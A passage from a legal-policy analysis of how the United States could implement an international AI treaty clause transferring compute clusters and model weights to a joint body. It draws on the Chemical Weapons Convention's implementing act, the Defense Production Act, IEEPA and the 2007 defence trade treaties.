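The President might argue from past practice, as the government did for claims settlements. He would need a long record of presidents giving away federal property by executive agreement alone, with Congress aware and not objecting. The best-known example is the 1940 transfer of destroyers to Britain, but Attorney General Jackson's opinion relied on statutes for that part of the deal. Congress has also legislated extensively on how agencies dispose of their equipment. If the President's order departed from those rules, the agreement would be in the same position as the potato agreement with Canada in *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.*,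 which the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce because it conflicted with a statute.

The President could with more confidence promise other countries that the department will share computing time or lend equipment, if existing law allows it, since he would be committing officials only to what they may already do. He might also have more freedom with a military cluster. As commander in chief, he could probably place one at an allied base under American control, but transferring its ownership would still be a disposal of property.

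A sole executive agreement might also be less secure internationally than an Article II treaty. A later administration could argue more plausibly that the agreement was invalid under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, the narrow exception for consent that manifestly broke domestic rules. The argument would probably still fail, because American presidents routinely make binding agreements without the Senate, and a foreign government could hardly be expected to know the limits of that power when American scholars are unsure of them.

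### Limb B: taking a laboratory's assets

The Iran orders are weak support for limb B. Carter made American banks hand over billions of dollars, but the money was Iran's and the banks only held it. IEEPA applies to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and OpenAI's model weights belong to an American company.

To find a foreign interest, government lawyers might point to foreign shareholders, though a shareholder does not normally own the company's property. They might also argue that the agreement itself gave the joint body's members an interest in the weights, but then the President would be creating the condition on which his power depended. He would also have to declare an emergency over an unusual threat that came mainly from abroad. Even if he met every other condition, it is unclear whether he could give the joint body ownership, because IEEPA does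 not let him take title. After *Learning Resources*, judges are unlikely to interpret his powers generously on any of these points.

IEEPA would fit better if a foreign government owned chips in an American data centre. In a genuine emergency, the President could freeze them and direct where they went. Sending the chips to the joint body would still go beyond what Carter did, because he returned Iran's assets to Iran or set them aside to pay its creditors.

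The power to settle claims does not reach the laboratories' property either, because it covers only rights to sue. If another member state seized an American company's data centre on its own territory and gave it to the joint body, the company would have a claim against that government. The President could probably settle that claim as part of the AI agreement, particularly if he arranged for a tribunal to decide what the company should receive. He could not use the same power to make the company give up a data centre in Texas.

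An agreement could also help with a voluntary transfer. Suppose a developer was willing to give the joint body a copy of its weights, but a state law on the export of AI systems prevented it. The President's agreement might override that law under the reasoning in *Garamendi*. But a court following *Medellín* would first ask whether presidents had a long and accepted practice of making agreements on such a subject, and they have none for AI. Lower courts would have to choose between the two approaches without a decision to guide them.

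If the President used the force of law against an unwilling laboratory, his position would resemble Truman's when he seized the steel mills. The laboratory would also have a much better claim to compensation than Dames & Moore had for its attachments, because its ownership never depended on a licence that the Treasury could revoke. The strength of that claim would count against the President in court. Justice Douglas, who had written broadly about executive agreements in *Pink*, argued in *Youngstown* that only the branch able to pay for a seizure can authorise one.

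## What did the United States need to legislate for the Chemical Weapons Convention?

Congress's statute for the Chemical Weapons Convention had to apply a security treaty to private industry. The convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Each party had to declare and destroy any weapons it owned. Because a government could cheat by making poison gas or its ingredients in an ordinary chemical plant, the negotiators also opened private plants to inspection.

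The convention is a useful comparison for limb B of the model clause, which covers private laboratories. Most of the property the convention covers belongs to companies and has legitimate commercial uses. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, may learn trade secrets during a visit.

*Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), a proposed rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, explains how the convention's declarations and inspections work. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, based on their toxicity, their history as weapons and their commercial uses. Schedule 1 includes sarin and ricin, and a plant must be declared if it makes more than 100 grams of these chemicals in a year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3, which includes phosgene, a gas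 that armies used in the First World War and that manufacturers now use to make plastics. OPCW inspectors routinely visit declared plants whose activity is above certain levels. A government that suspects a violation can also request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory.

### A treaty that calls for legislation

Article VII of the convention requires parties to legislate, so it is hard to argue that the convention is self-executing. Each party must adopt the measures needed to carry out its obligations, "in accordance with its constitutional processes". It must enact criminal laws that forbid people and companies to do anything the convention forbids to governments, and those laws must also apply to its nationals abroad. Each party must also designate a national authority to deal with the OPCW, and tell the OPCW what laws and administrative measures it has adopted.

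This wording resembles that of the plant protection convention, which Justice Stevens cited in *Medellín* as an example of a treaty that plainly expects legislation. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), Chief Justice Roberts later described the Chemical Weapons Convention as not self-executing. Goldman (2002), a Commerce Department official responsible for the chemical industry's compliance, called the duty to enact criminal laws "paramount".

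The United States needed new legislation for the convention mostly to cover private companies. The President could already order the armed forces not to use chemical weapons, and in 1985 Congress had told the Defense Department to destroy most of its stockpile.

### Three years from ratification to inspection

The Senate consented to the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, and President Bill Clinton ratified it the next day. The first declarations were due within 30 days after the convention took effect. The US government declared its own weapons on time, but it had no general power to make chemical companies report their activities or admit OPCW inspectors.

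The White House supported a free-standing implementing bill, S. 610, and opposed combining it with sanctions on foreign companies that helped Iran's missile programme. Congress combined them anyway in the *Iran Missile Proliferation Sanctions Act of 1998*, with the sanctions in Title I and the chemical weapons provisions in Title II. The Senate approved the bill by 90 votes to 4 and the House by 392 to 22, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Vetoes Sanctions Bill; Sets, Imposes New Sanctions on Russia*.

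Clinton vetoed the bill on 23 June 1998 because of the sanctions. His *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval Legislation* (1998) objected that the sanctions would apply on weak evidence and punish minor transfers as severely as major ones. It also acknowledged that, without a statute, the United States had "not yet fully carried out its obligations" under the convention. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton Vetoes Bill With CWC Provision* (1998) called this "technical noncompliance" and explained that the government could not declare relevant activities at commercial plants.

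Hardly anyone in Congress had voted against the combined bill, and Clinton wrote that its chemical weapons provisions had strong support from both parties. The United States was therefore in breach because of a dispute about Iran and Russia. Even if most members favoured a statute for AI assets, it could be delayed in the same way if others attached a proposal that the President would not accept.

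President Clinton asked for a separate bill, but Congress put the chemical weapons provisions into a large spending law. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* became law on 21 October 1998, almost eighteen months after the convention entered into force.

Companies still had no reporting rules to follow, because the Act left the details to regulations. Clinton did not assign the work to particular departments until 25 June 1999, in an executive order reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The Commerce Department proposed regulations in July and took comments until 20 August. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) put an interim version into effect on 30 December. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* reported that this effectively ended more than two years of technical U.S. non-compliance.

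The first US industry declarations came later still, in March 2000, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as the export bureau is now called. BIS says the first inspection of an American commercial plant was complete in May. By the start of that month, the OPCW had already finished or begun 237 industry inspections under the convention, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

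The delay left one of the world's largest chemical industries out of the verification system for almost three years. The OPCW chooses which plants to visit based on what governments declare, and *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes accurate and timely declarations as a prerequisite for the whole system.

Congress was responsible for only about half of that time. About seventeen months passed between the Act and the first industry declarations, while the executive branch assigned the work and wrote the rules. Companies also needed time to collect old data. The proposed rule required figures from 1994, 1995 and 1996 from some plants, and required disclosure of whether a plant had made certain chemicals for weapons at any time since 1946.

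### A national authority that could demand reports

Under the Act, the State Department became the national authority that Article VII requires, working with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Justice departments. The President could probably have chosen a department without Congress, since this mainly meant assigning work within the executive branch. But he could not have required a private company to answer the department's questions on his own authority.

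The Act filled that gap by requiring regulations that oblige anyone who makes, processes, consumes, imports or exports the relevant chemicals to keep records and submit reports. Congress limited the reports to what the OPCW needs. It also said generally that the President "is authorized to implement and carry out" both the Act and the convention. That clause would make it hard to argue that he lacked Congress's support for an ordinary step under the treaty, though the Act's specific limits would still apply.

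The executive branch used older statutes for some of the convention's trade rules. The Commerce Department had issued export rules in May 1999 under its existing powers. The import restrictions relied on IEEPA, the emergency powers statute behind the Iran orders, and on an emergency over weapons of mass destruction that Clinton had declared in 1994. IEEPA worked for imports, but it did not provide a way to inspect factories inside the United States.

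The government's own sites were simpler to deal with. The proposed regulations did not apply to Defense and Energy department facilities, and other agencies could opt out. The President can direct those departments without a regulation aimed at the public, as long as they already have the necessary legal powers and money.

### Crimes and civil penalties

Article VII requires criminal laws, which a treaty almost certainly cannot create by itself. An earlier federal offence covered the use of chemical weapons, but the convention also bans making and keeping them. The Act replaced that offence with a broader one, which makes it a crime for anyone knowingly to develop, produce, acquire, transfer, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to threaten to use one. The prohibition also covers Americans abroad, as the convention requires.

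A company that hides a plant from inspectors may never have made a weapon, so the treaty system also needed penalties for obstruction and poor record-keeping. These are the main penalties in the 1998 text:

| Conduct | Civil penalty | Criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Making, holding or using a chemical weapon | Up to $100,000 for each violation | A fine or prison for any number of years; death or life imprisonment if someone dies |
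| Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection | Up to $25,000 for each violation, with each day counted separately | A fine or up to one year in prison if the person acts knowingly |
| Wilfully failing to keep records or submit reports | Up to $5,000 for each violation | A fine or up to one year in prison if the person acts knowingly |

Courts can also order a company to stop obstructing an inspection or to take any action that the Act or the convention requires. Congress changed bankruptcy law so that a company could not use a bankruptcy filing to halt regulatory enforcement by the government or by an organisation acting under the convention. The penalties for making or using a chemical weapon include forfeiture of property used in the offence, and the President can suspend the offender's right to export goods.

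### Consent or a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter a workplace whose owner refused to admit them. OPCW inspections would raise the same constitutional problem, which a treaty could not remove.

The Act therefore requires the government to ask for the owner's consent, which the owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government must go to a judge. For a routine inspection it needs an administrative warrant, which does not depend on suspicion of a crime. The government's affidavit must show, among other things, that the convention is in force, that the plant must report, and that the OPCW chose it by the agreed procedures. If the affidavit is complete, the judge "shall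 promptly issue" the warrant. An owner who declines to consent should not be liable for obstruction, but one who blocks an inspection under a valid warrant would be.

If the owner of a plant refuses consent to a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant. To get one, it must show probable cause, which means reasonable grounds to believe that someone has violated the Act. The country requesting the inspection might be relying on secret intelligence that it does not want to give an American judge, or on a suspicion that falls short of probable cause. The United States might then be unable to force the owner to open the plant.

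The negotiators anticipated that inspections might conflict with constitutional rights. For challenge inspections, the convention's verification annex requires a government to allow the greatest possible access while "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property and searches. Without those words, the United States would have been much more clearly in breach if an American judge refused a warrant.

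Congress also expected companies to challenge the procedure in court. Anyone subject to a search could contest the Act's constitutionality, and until the end of 2000 trial courts had to give such a case priority over almost all others. Appeals had to go directly to the full appeals court instead of the usual three-judge panel.

Other provisions limit inspections. The State Department must notify the owner, normally within six hours of hearing from the OPCW about a routine inspection. An FBI agent must accompany the inspectors, but nobody from the Environmental Protection Agency or the federal workplace safety agency may do so, presumably so that companies need not fear an environmental or safety investigation at the same time. Inspectors may not examine pricing, personnel or research data unless the convention requires it. The government also may not make a company give up its constitutional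 rights as a condition of a federal contract, which would have been an easy way to avoid the warrant procedure.

### Claims for lost trade secrets

Before the Act, a company would have had trouble recovering its loss if a foreign inspector passed its production method to a competitor. OPCW inspectors have immunities like those of diplomats, and the US government could have argued that it was not responsible for what they did. It might also have relied on its immunity from suit, or on the statute that keeps most treaty-based claims out of the Court of Federal Claims.

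Congress removed these obstacles by making the United States legally responsible for the inspectors' actions. If an OPCW employee's action amounts to taking private property without compensation, the Act treats it as a US government action for a public purpose. The company can sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and the government "may not raise sovereign immunity as a defense". A separate provision lets people sue in the district courts over torts, such as negligent damage to a plant.

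A company that wants compensation for a taking must first give the State Department a year's notice, during which the department must seek a remedy through diplomacy or the convention's procedures. If the case goes ahead, the company must produce enough evidence to suggest that someone disclosed or took its proprietary information without permission. The government must then disprove the claim. Shifting the burden of proof helps the company, because it would rarely know exactly what happened to its data inside the OPCW.

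Congress also wanted to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An inspector whose conduct makes the United States liable faces at least ten years of sanctions, as does any foreign company that knowingly helped to leak the information. A foreign government that did so faces at least five years, unless the President grants a waiver on national security grounds. Clinton had complained in his veto message that three such passages in the earlier bill could interfere with his exclusive constitutional powers. The corresponding passages of the October Act still require the executive branch to oppose certain international loans and to refuse visas to people involved in leaks, so Congress seems to have largely ignored his complaint.

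The Act also protects information that companies give the government. The public cannot obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act, and an official who wilfully discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to five years. The government can still send it to the OPCW, since that is the purpose of the reports.

These precautions seem to have worked, at least in the early years. Goldman counted 35 inspections between May 2000 and his speech in 2002, and BIS (2008) said that industry inspections had produced "no reported loss of proprietary or confidential business information". This evidence is limited because BIS was responsible for the inspections, and a company may not discover a leak or may prefer not to report it. Still, a company that had lost something valuable would have had a good financial reason to report it.

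### National security limits and their critics

Under the convention, a government with secrets to protect can cover equipment or restrict access to parts of a site, but it must still make a reasonable effort to show that it is complying. It has no general right to turn inspectors away. Under the Act, however, the President "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. This power applies to both routine and challenge inspections, and it gives him clear domestic authority to break a treaty obligation in an individual case.

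The Act also forbids anyone to send samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory, although the convention allows the OPCW to send samples to laboratories it has approved, which may be in other countries. Both restrictions are still in the U.S. Code, under *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

A third provision exempts plants from reporting and routine inspection for mixtures that contain less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. The convention lets its parties exempt low concentrations, but just under 80 percent does not seem low.

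Critics argue that these provisions weakened a treaty the United States had helped design. If the President can refuse an inspection, other leaders can claim the same right, including those whose plants American officials most want to inspect. If other countries copied the ban on exporting samples, suspicious results could be harder to confirm. The Arms Control Association also warned that several conditions in the December 1999 regulations might delay inspections.

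Defenders of the Act can argue that the convention would not have passed the Senate without some of these protections. The Senate attached 28 conditions to its consent. One required the President to certify that no samples would leave the country for analysis, and another required warrants if owners refused entry. The convention passed with seven votes more than it needed, so a promise to protect American companies may have decided the outcome. The refusal power has also had little effect on challenge inspections, because no country requested one during the convention's first 25 years.

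That answer justifies some provisions better than others. The Constitution required something like the warrant procedure, and the convention makes some allowance for it, but the President's power to refuse inspections has neither justification. The President's restraint in using that power also proves little, because its existence may discourage other governments from requesting inspections. In domestic law, however, the power is probably secure, because the last-in-time rule would favour the Act even if the convention's inspection articles were self-executing.

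### Bond v. United States

The Act's broad criminal offence reached the Supreme Court in a case that arose from an affair. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had fathered the child of her best friend, Myrlinda Haynes. Bond took an arsenic-based chemical from her employer and bought another chemical online. At least 24 times between November 2006 and June 2007, she went to Haynes's home and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. Haynes usually noticed the powder and avoided it. Her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

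Local police did little about Haynes's complaints, but postal inspectors put cameras around her home and filmed Bond. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison. She argued that the Constitution leaves ordinary assaults to the states, and that Congress could not use a treaty to take over their work.

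The Act's plain wording seemed to cover her. The Act defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm", and a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, research and law enforcement, but not revenge.

All nine justices nevertheless ruled for Bond in June 2014. Roberts, writing for six of them, held that the Act did not apply to her conduct. He reasoned that Congress normally leaves local crime to the states, so courts should not read a federal law to take over that responsibility without a clear statement. He found none in a statute about chemical warfare and terrorism, and he wrote that ordinary speakers would not describe what Bond did as using a chemical weapon. He also noted that Article VII refers to each country's constitutional processes.

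Justice Antonin Scalia thought this reading ignored the Act's definitions. He thought the statute plainly covered Bond's conduct and was unconstitutional for that reason. He has the better argument about the text, since Roberts had to find an ambiguity in a definition that seems fairly clear. But Roberts's reading let the Court free Bond without deciding how far Congress can go to carry out a treaty.

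The leading case on that question is *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). The Supreme Court upheld a statute protecting migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, although lower courts had struck down a similar law passed without a treaty. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if a treaty is valid, Congress can pass the laws necessary and proper to carry it out. A treaty may therefore support a statute that Congress could not otherwise enact.

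Scalia wanted to abandon Holmes's rule from *Missouri v. Holland*. He argued that the Constitution lets Congress pass laws to help the President make treaties, but that a treaty, once made, does not expand Congress's power to legislate. Justice Clarence Thomas joined that argument, and Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that the treaty power covers only matters of genuine international concern. The majority left Holmes's rule in place.

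A statute on AI laboratories would be less vulnerable to this dispute. Prosecutors had to defend Bond's conviction under the treaty power because they had given up the argument that Congress's power over interstate commerce supported it. Leading AI companies sell their services nationwide and rent computers in many states, so Congress could regulate them under its commerce power even if the Court overruled *Missouri v. Holland*. *Bond* matters more for the statute's wording. If Congress made it a crime to keep undeclared "AI model weights" without setting a size limit, a court might refuse to apply the law to a student with a small model on a laptop.

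### The worldwide record

Other governments have also been slow to legislate. By 31 July 2025, 166 of the convention's 193 parties (86 percent) had reported some implementing legislation, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Only 130 had laws covering all seven of the OPCW's "initial measures", which include definitions, prohibitions, penalties, controls on chemicals and their trade, and criminal laws that apply abroad. These measures are the minimum for a country with no chemical weapons and no plants to declare, so a country with a large chemical industry needs more.

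Of the remaining 63 parties, 36 had laws covering some of the initial measures, and 27 had adopted no legislation or had not reported any to the OPCW. Progress is now very slow. A year earlier, OPCW (2024) had counted 164 parties with legislation and 128 with all the initial measures. Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, welcomed the increase of two but urged the others to legislate without delay.

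The figures rely on governments' own reports, and only nine of the 27 answered the OPCW's request for information in 2025. Some may have laws they have not reported, and a government that reports a full set of laws may not enforce them. Of the 193 parties, 192 have set up a national authority, which governments can usually do without the legislature. Criminal penalties and powers over companies generally need a legislative vote.

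More recent figures concern declarations, not legislation. OPCW (2026) reported that 66 parties with activities to declare had filed their declarations for 2025 by the 31 March 2026 deadline, compared with 69 the year before. The number of parties had not changed by November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

### What the convention leaves with the owner

The convention regulates private plants and opens them to inspectors, but companies still own their factories, chemicals and formulas. Governments had to destroy their declared weapons under OPCW supervision, not transfer them to the organization. The United States finished destroying its declared weapons in July 2023.

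The 1998 Act therefore has no procedure for acquiring a working plant from a law-abiding owner, valuing it or delivering it to an international body. Its forfeiture provisions apply to criminals, and its compensation provisions apply when something has gone wrong during an inspection. The Act is a fairly close precedent for the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, which would require AI companies to declare their computing clusters and admit inspectors. It is a much weaker precedent for limb B, which would require companies to give up their clusters.

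The difference is clearest for model weights. Under the Act, a company can claim compensation if an international inspector takes its proprietary information without permission. Limb B would require the government to deliberately give such information to an international body, so every successful transfer of a company's weights would raise the question of compensation, which arises under the Act only after accidents or misconduct.

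## What would an implementing statute for AI assets have to contain?

A government lawyer carrying out the model clause would first look for powers Congress has already granted, since using an existing statute would avoid a vote. The most likely sources are the Defense Production Act, the emergency powers statute IEEPA and the statutes on disposing of federal property.

### What existing statutes could do

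The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to reaching limb B. Title I lets the President make companies accept government contracts and fill them before other orders when national defence requires it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Title III lets him pay for more production through loans, purchases and subsidies. The Energy Department could therefore order chips or cloud computing time and have its orders filled first. It could give the joint body some of that computing time if another law let it share what it had bought.

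The President would have to justify this as national defence, which would be easier for a project among allies than for one that included China. He would also need money, and under Title III, purchases of more than $50 million to fix an industrial shortfall normally need an act of Congress. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues used, $50 million would buy about 1,600 H100-equivalents, less than a sixth of Lux's capacity.

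Title I also only lets the government buy, and a developer that keeps its weights secret does not sell them. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can generally refuse a priority order for something it does not supply. The original act let the President requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The power still existed when Truman seized the steel mills, but his lawyers told the Supreme Court that the requisition procedure was too cumbersome for the emergency. A court today would be unlikely to find the same power in the titles that Congress kept.

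Most of the act is temporary, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, according to Haynes Boone's legal alert *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extends the act only to 11 December 2026, when the current stopgap funding law expires. On 30 November, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that lawmakers had no agreed plan for that deadline, though another stopgap seemed inevitable. A pending House bill would renew the act until 2031 but allow the use of Title I only in a declared emergency, a declared disaster or a public health emergency, so a promise to an international body would not by itself permit its use.

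IEEPA would do less, because it covers only property with a foreign interest, which excludes an American developer's own weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) lists the act's powers, which let a president block, compel or cancel dealings. None of them plainly covers giving property away. Congress added a power to confiscate in 2001, but only against foreigners involved in attacks on the United States or hostilities with it.

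The general disposal statutes would not be enough for limb A, because they cover only equipment that an agency has decided it no longer needs. Other federal agencies have first claim on that equipment, followed by states and certain charities, before any public sale. Federal laboratories can lend or give research equipment to schools and nonprofit organisations, but only if it is surplus to their needs. These rules might help the joint body obtain a retired machine, if that body qualified as a recipient. They would not let the Energy Department give up Lux while scientists were using it.

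None of these laws provides the annual payment in limb C or implements the Council's quotas under limb D, so the government would need a new statute. The closest precedent for a statute that shares sensitive technology began as an attempt to avoid legislation.

### The defence trade treaties of 2007

American companies need a State Department licence to export most military technology. They were filing several thousand applications a year for Britain and Australia, and the department granted virtually all of them, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Defense Trade Cooperation Treaties with the United Kingdom and Australia* (2010). In 2000, Congress let the President exempt a country from licensing if it made a binding agreement to control American weapons as strictly as the United States did. Britain, then in the European Union, could not give blanket assurances about re-exports,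 and Australian law also caused difficulties, so the agreements reached in 2003 did not meet the statute's terms. The administration asked Congress to relax them. The Senate did so in its version of a defence bill, but the final bill omitted the change.

The administration then bypassed the House by using treaties, signing one with Britain in June 2007 and one with Australia that September. Each treaty's preamble described its provisions as "self-executing in the United States". The U.S. Senate's *Treaty with United Kingdom Concerning Defense Trade Cooperation* (2007) reproduces the State Department's assurance that "no additional legislation will be required" to create the exemption. Separate implementing arrangements, which senators could read but would not vote on, would settle which companies and projects qualified.

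Nine months after the British treaty, Chief Justice Roberts recommended in *Medellín* that treaties state plainly when they have domestic force. These two treaties did, but senators still objected, mainly because of penalties. Existing criminal penalties applied to violations of the Arms Export Control Act, and the treaties displaced part of that act, so an exporter who misused the exemption might have committed no offence.

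The executive branch first argued that the treaties themselves authorised regulations with penalties, and later that anyone who broke the treaty rules was again subject to the old act. It drafted several sets of regulations to satisfy the committee and the Justice Department. The Heritage Foundation's *Now Is the Time to Seek Ratification of the U.S.–Australia Defense Trade* objected that Congress would not have a full chance to consider rules that created criminal liability. The Obama administration eventually supported a statute, and in September 2010 it told the committee that the treaties were not self-executing after all.

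The Senate Foreign Relations Committee called the preamble unprecedented and proposed a declaration contradicting it. Because a preamble imposes no obligations, the committee did not ask for a change to the text. If the same words had been in an operative article, it would have asked for a change, and Britain and Australia would have had to agree to it. Supporters of an AI treaty who put self-execution in the operative text should expect the same request. The committee also thought that consulting senators during the negotiations could have avoided many of the problems that caused a delay of nearly three years.

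The Congressional Record (2010) shows the Senate passing the implementing bill by unanimous consent on 27 September. The House took up the bill on 28 September, and the Senate turned to the treaties on 29 September. The *Security Cooperation Act of 2010* became law on 8 October. It created a licensing exemption that would take effect for each treaty only once that treaty was in force, and it extended the existing penalties to violations of the treaties. It also excluded certain missile technology and items for designing nuclear weapons from the exemption, so that the executive branch could not add them later by agreement.

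The two treaties removed a licensing requirement for companies that wanted to export. The Act's treaty provisions did not take anyone's property or appropriate money, and those are the hardest parts of limbs B and C.

### The provisions

A statute for the model clause would need at least eight provisions.

| Provision | Gap it fills | If Congress leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Power to acquire private assets | No current law lets officials take a developer's weights or running chips | Companies can refuse, and a court would probably stop a seizure |
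| Power to convey assets to the joint body | Disposal laws mostly cover surplus equipment | The government could acquire assets but might have to keep them |
| Permission to export | Export controls still apply to technology promised by treaty | The Commerce Department could delay or refuse a transfer |
| Money | Only an appropriation releases public funds | Limb C goes unpaid, and nobody can move the machines |
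| Compensation | The Constitution requires payment but sets no procedure | Owners could spend years in court over the price |
| Penalties | A treaty almost certainly cannot create crimes | A company could hide a copy of its weights at little risk |
| A responsible agency | The clause binds "each Party" and names no official | The President could assign the work himself, but perhaps slowly |
| A rule for later quotas | A Council decision gives US officials no new power | Each increase needs another act |

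The statute would have to specify what the government takes. For weights, Congress must decide whether to take one copy or every copy, which the model clause leaves open. For clusters, the statute should bring the owner, the developer that rents the chips and any lender into one proceeding, and give the joint body clean title. It should also define "frontier developer" by a measurable threshold, so that a court cannot narrow the term as the Supreme Court narrowed "chemical weapon" in *Bond*.

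The easiest way to organise compensation would be to follow the model of federal land cases. When the government needs land urgently, it can file a declaration, deposit its estimate of the value and take title at once, and a court settles the final price later. That procedure does not cover chips or files, but Congress could extend it to them. Model weights would very likely count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause can protect trade secrets, whose value depends on keeping them from others. A developer could therefore claim a large loss even if it kept its own copy of the weights.

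The transfer could be very expensive. Belfield estimates that buying the leading companies would cost trillions of dollars. By comparison, Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for all Defense Production Act activities since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. Limb B would cost less than buying the companies because they would keep their staff and other businesses, and copying weights should cost less than taking every copy. Congress would still want an estimate before it voted.

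To convey the government's own machines, drafters could borrow from another part of the *Security Cooperation Act of 2010*, which authorised the President to transfer eight old naval vessels. It named each ship and its recipient, such as the minehunters *Kingfisher* and *Cormorant* for India, and charged the recipients for the cost of the transfer. A similar provision for limb A might read:

> The Secretary of Energy shall convey to the Organization all right, title and interest of the United States in each cluster listed in Schedule 1, notwithstanding any other law on the disposal of federal property.

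The words "notwithstanding any other law" would override the rule that equipment must be surplus. The word "shall" would impose a duty on a named official, which would also strengthen the joint body's case if it sued. If Congress did not want such suits, it could bar them in the statute.

Export rules would matter even if the hardware never left Tennessee, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export. The rules are also changing quickly. Since 19 November 2026, some overseas data centres have needed licences to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries including China, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The statute should exempt deliveries to the joint body from these rules and state whether the body may pass weights on. It could follow the defence trade treaties,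 under which approved companies and agencies could exchange items freely but needed American consent to send them to anyone else.

An act that authorises spending usually leaves the appropriation to a later bill. The first payment might then fall due under a stopgap funding law, when agencies generally cannot start new programmes. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the September 2026 stopgap bars the Defense Department from starting new production. Appropriating the first year's contribution and the compensation deposits in the implementing act would avoid this problem.

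The act should prohibit deleting listed weights, selling listed chips or moving either abroad, with penalties that apply from the day the President signs it. Otherwise, developers would have months to take those steps. The power to transfer the assets should take effect only when the treaty is in force. If the treaty required the surrender of every copy, the main offence after delivery would be keeping a hidden one.

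Under the 2010 Act, any substantive change to the defence trade arrangements needs new legislation, and even a technical change requires 15 days' notice to Congress. If the same rule applied to compute quotas under limb D, the United States would be in breach whenever Congress missed the Council's deadline. A better compromise would be for the statute to set a ceiling and let the Secretary of State accept a quota below it after giving Congress 15 days' notice.

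### Three ways to get approval

Congress could pass this statute alongside a treaty, in the same act that approves the agreement, or before anyone signs.

| Route | Votes needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty plus a statute | Two thirds of the senators present, then a majority in each house and usually 60 senators to end debate | The Senate consents but the statute stalls |
| Congressional-executive agreement, approved and implemented in one act | A majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Senators insist that so large a commitment needs a treaty |
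| Statute before signature | The same as for one act | Congress sets terms that other governments reject |

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that from January 2027 Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173. If every Democrat voted for the agreement, an Article II treaty would need eleven Republican votes with all senators voting, while an ordinary bill would need four to overcome a filibuster. Even routine bills can fall short of the 60 votes needed to do that. In July, a motion to begin debating the annual defence bill failed with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

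If Congress legislated before the treaty was signed, other governments would know that the President could deliver. But they might not accept conditions written in advance. In 2000, Congress set the conditions for a defence trade exemption, and three years later American negotiators could not get two of the country's closest allies to meet them. Vaguer conditions would give negotiators more room, but judges might then read the President's powers narrowly, particularly where private property was at stake.

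A treaty followed by a statute is the most traditional route, and it would give limb A a second legal basis under *Edwards v. Carter*. But the Senate can approve the treaty well before Congress passes the statute, as happened with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A single act that approves the agreement and grants the powers would avoid that gap. Scholars still dispute whether Congress can always use this form in place of a treaty. Congress has used it for important agreements, including the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles, which it approved by joint resolution. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement challenged its form, a federal appeals court dismissed the case as a political question. The domestic risk is also smaller than the dispute suggests, because American officials would be acting under provisions that rest on Congress's own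 powers over property, commerce and spending. Even if a court doubted the form of the agreement, it would have no obvious reason to strike down those provisions.

For the model clause, the single act therefore looks best unless the President is sure of 67 senators. Its weakness is that members could amend it. Congress has sometimes agreed in advance to vote on trade agreements without amendments, and the President should ask for the same procedure here before signing.

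### Making the treaty wait

Whichever route the President chooses, the treaty can prevent an early default. Article 20 of the British defence trade treaty delayed entry into force until each government confirmed that it had completed "the necessary domestic requirements". That wording let each government decide what was necessary, and in 2007 the State Department planned to confirm as soon as the Senate had consented and the President had ratified, which would have brought the treaty into force without a statute.

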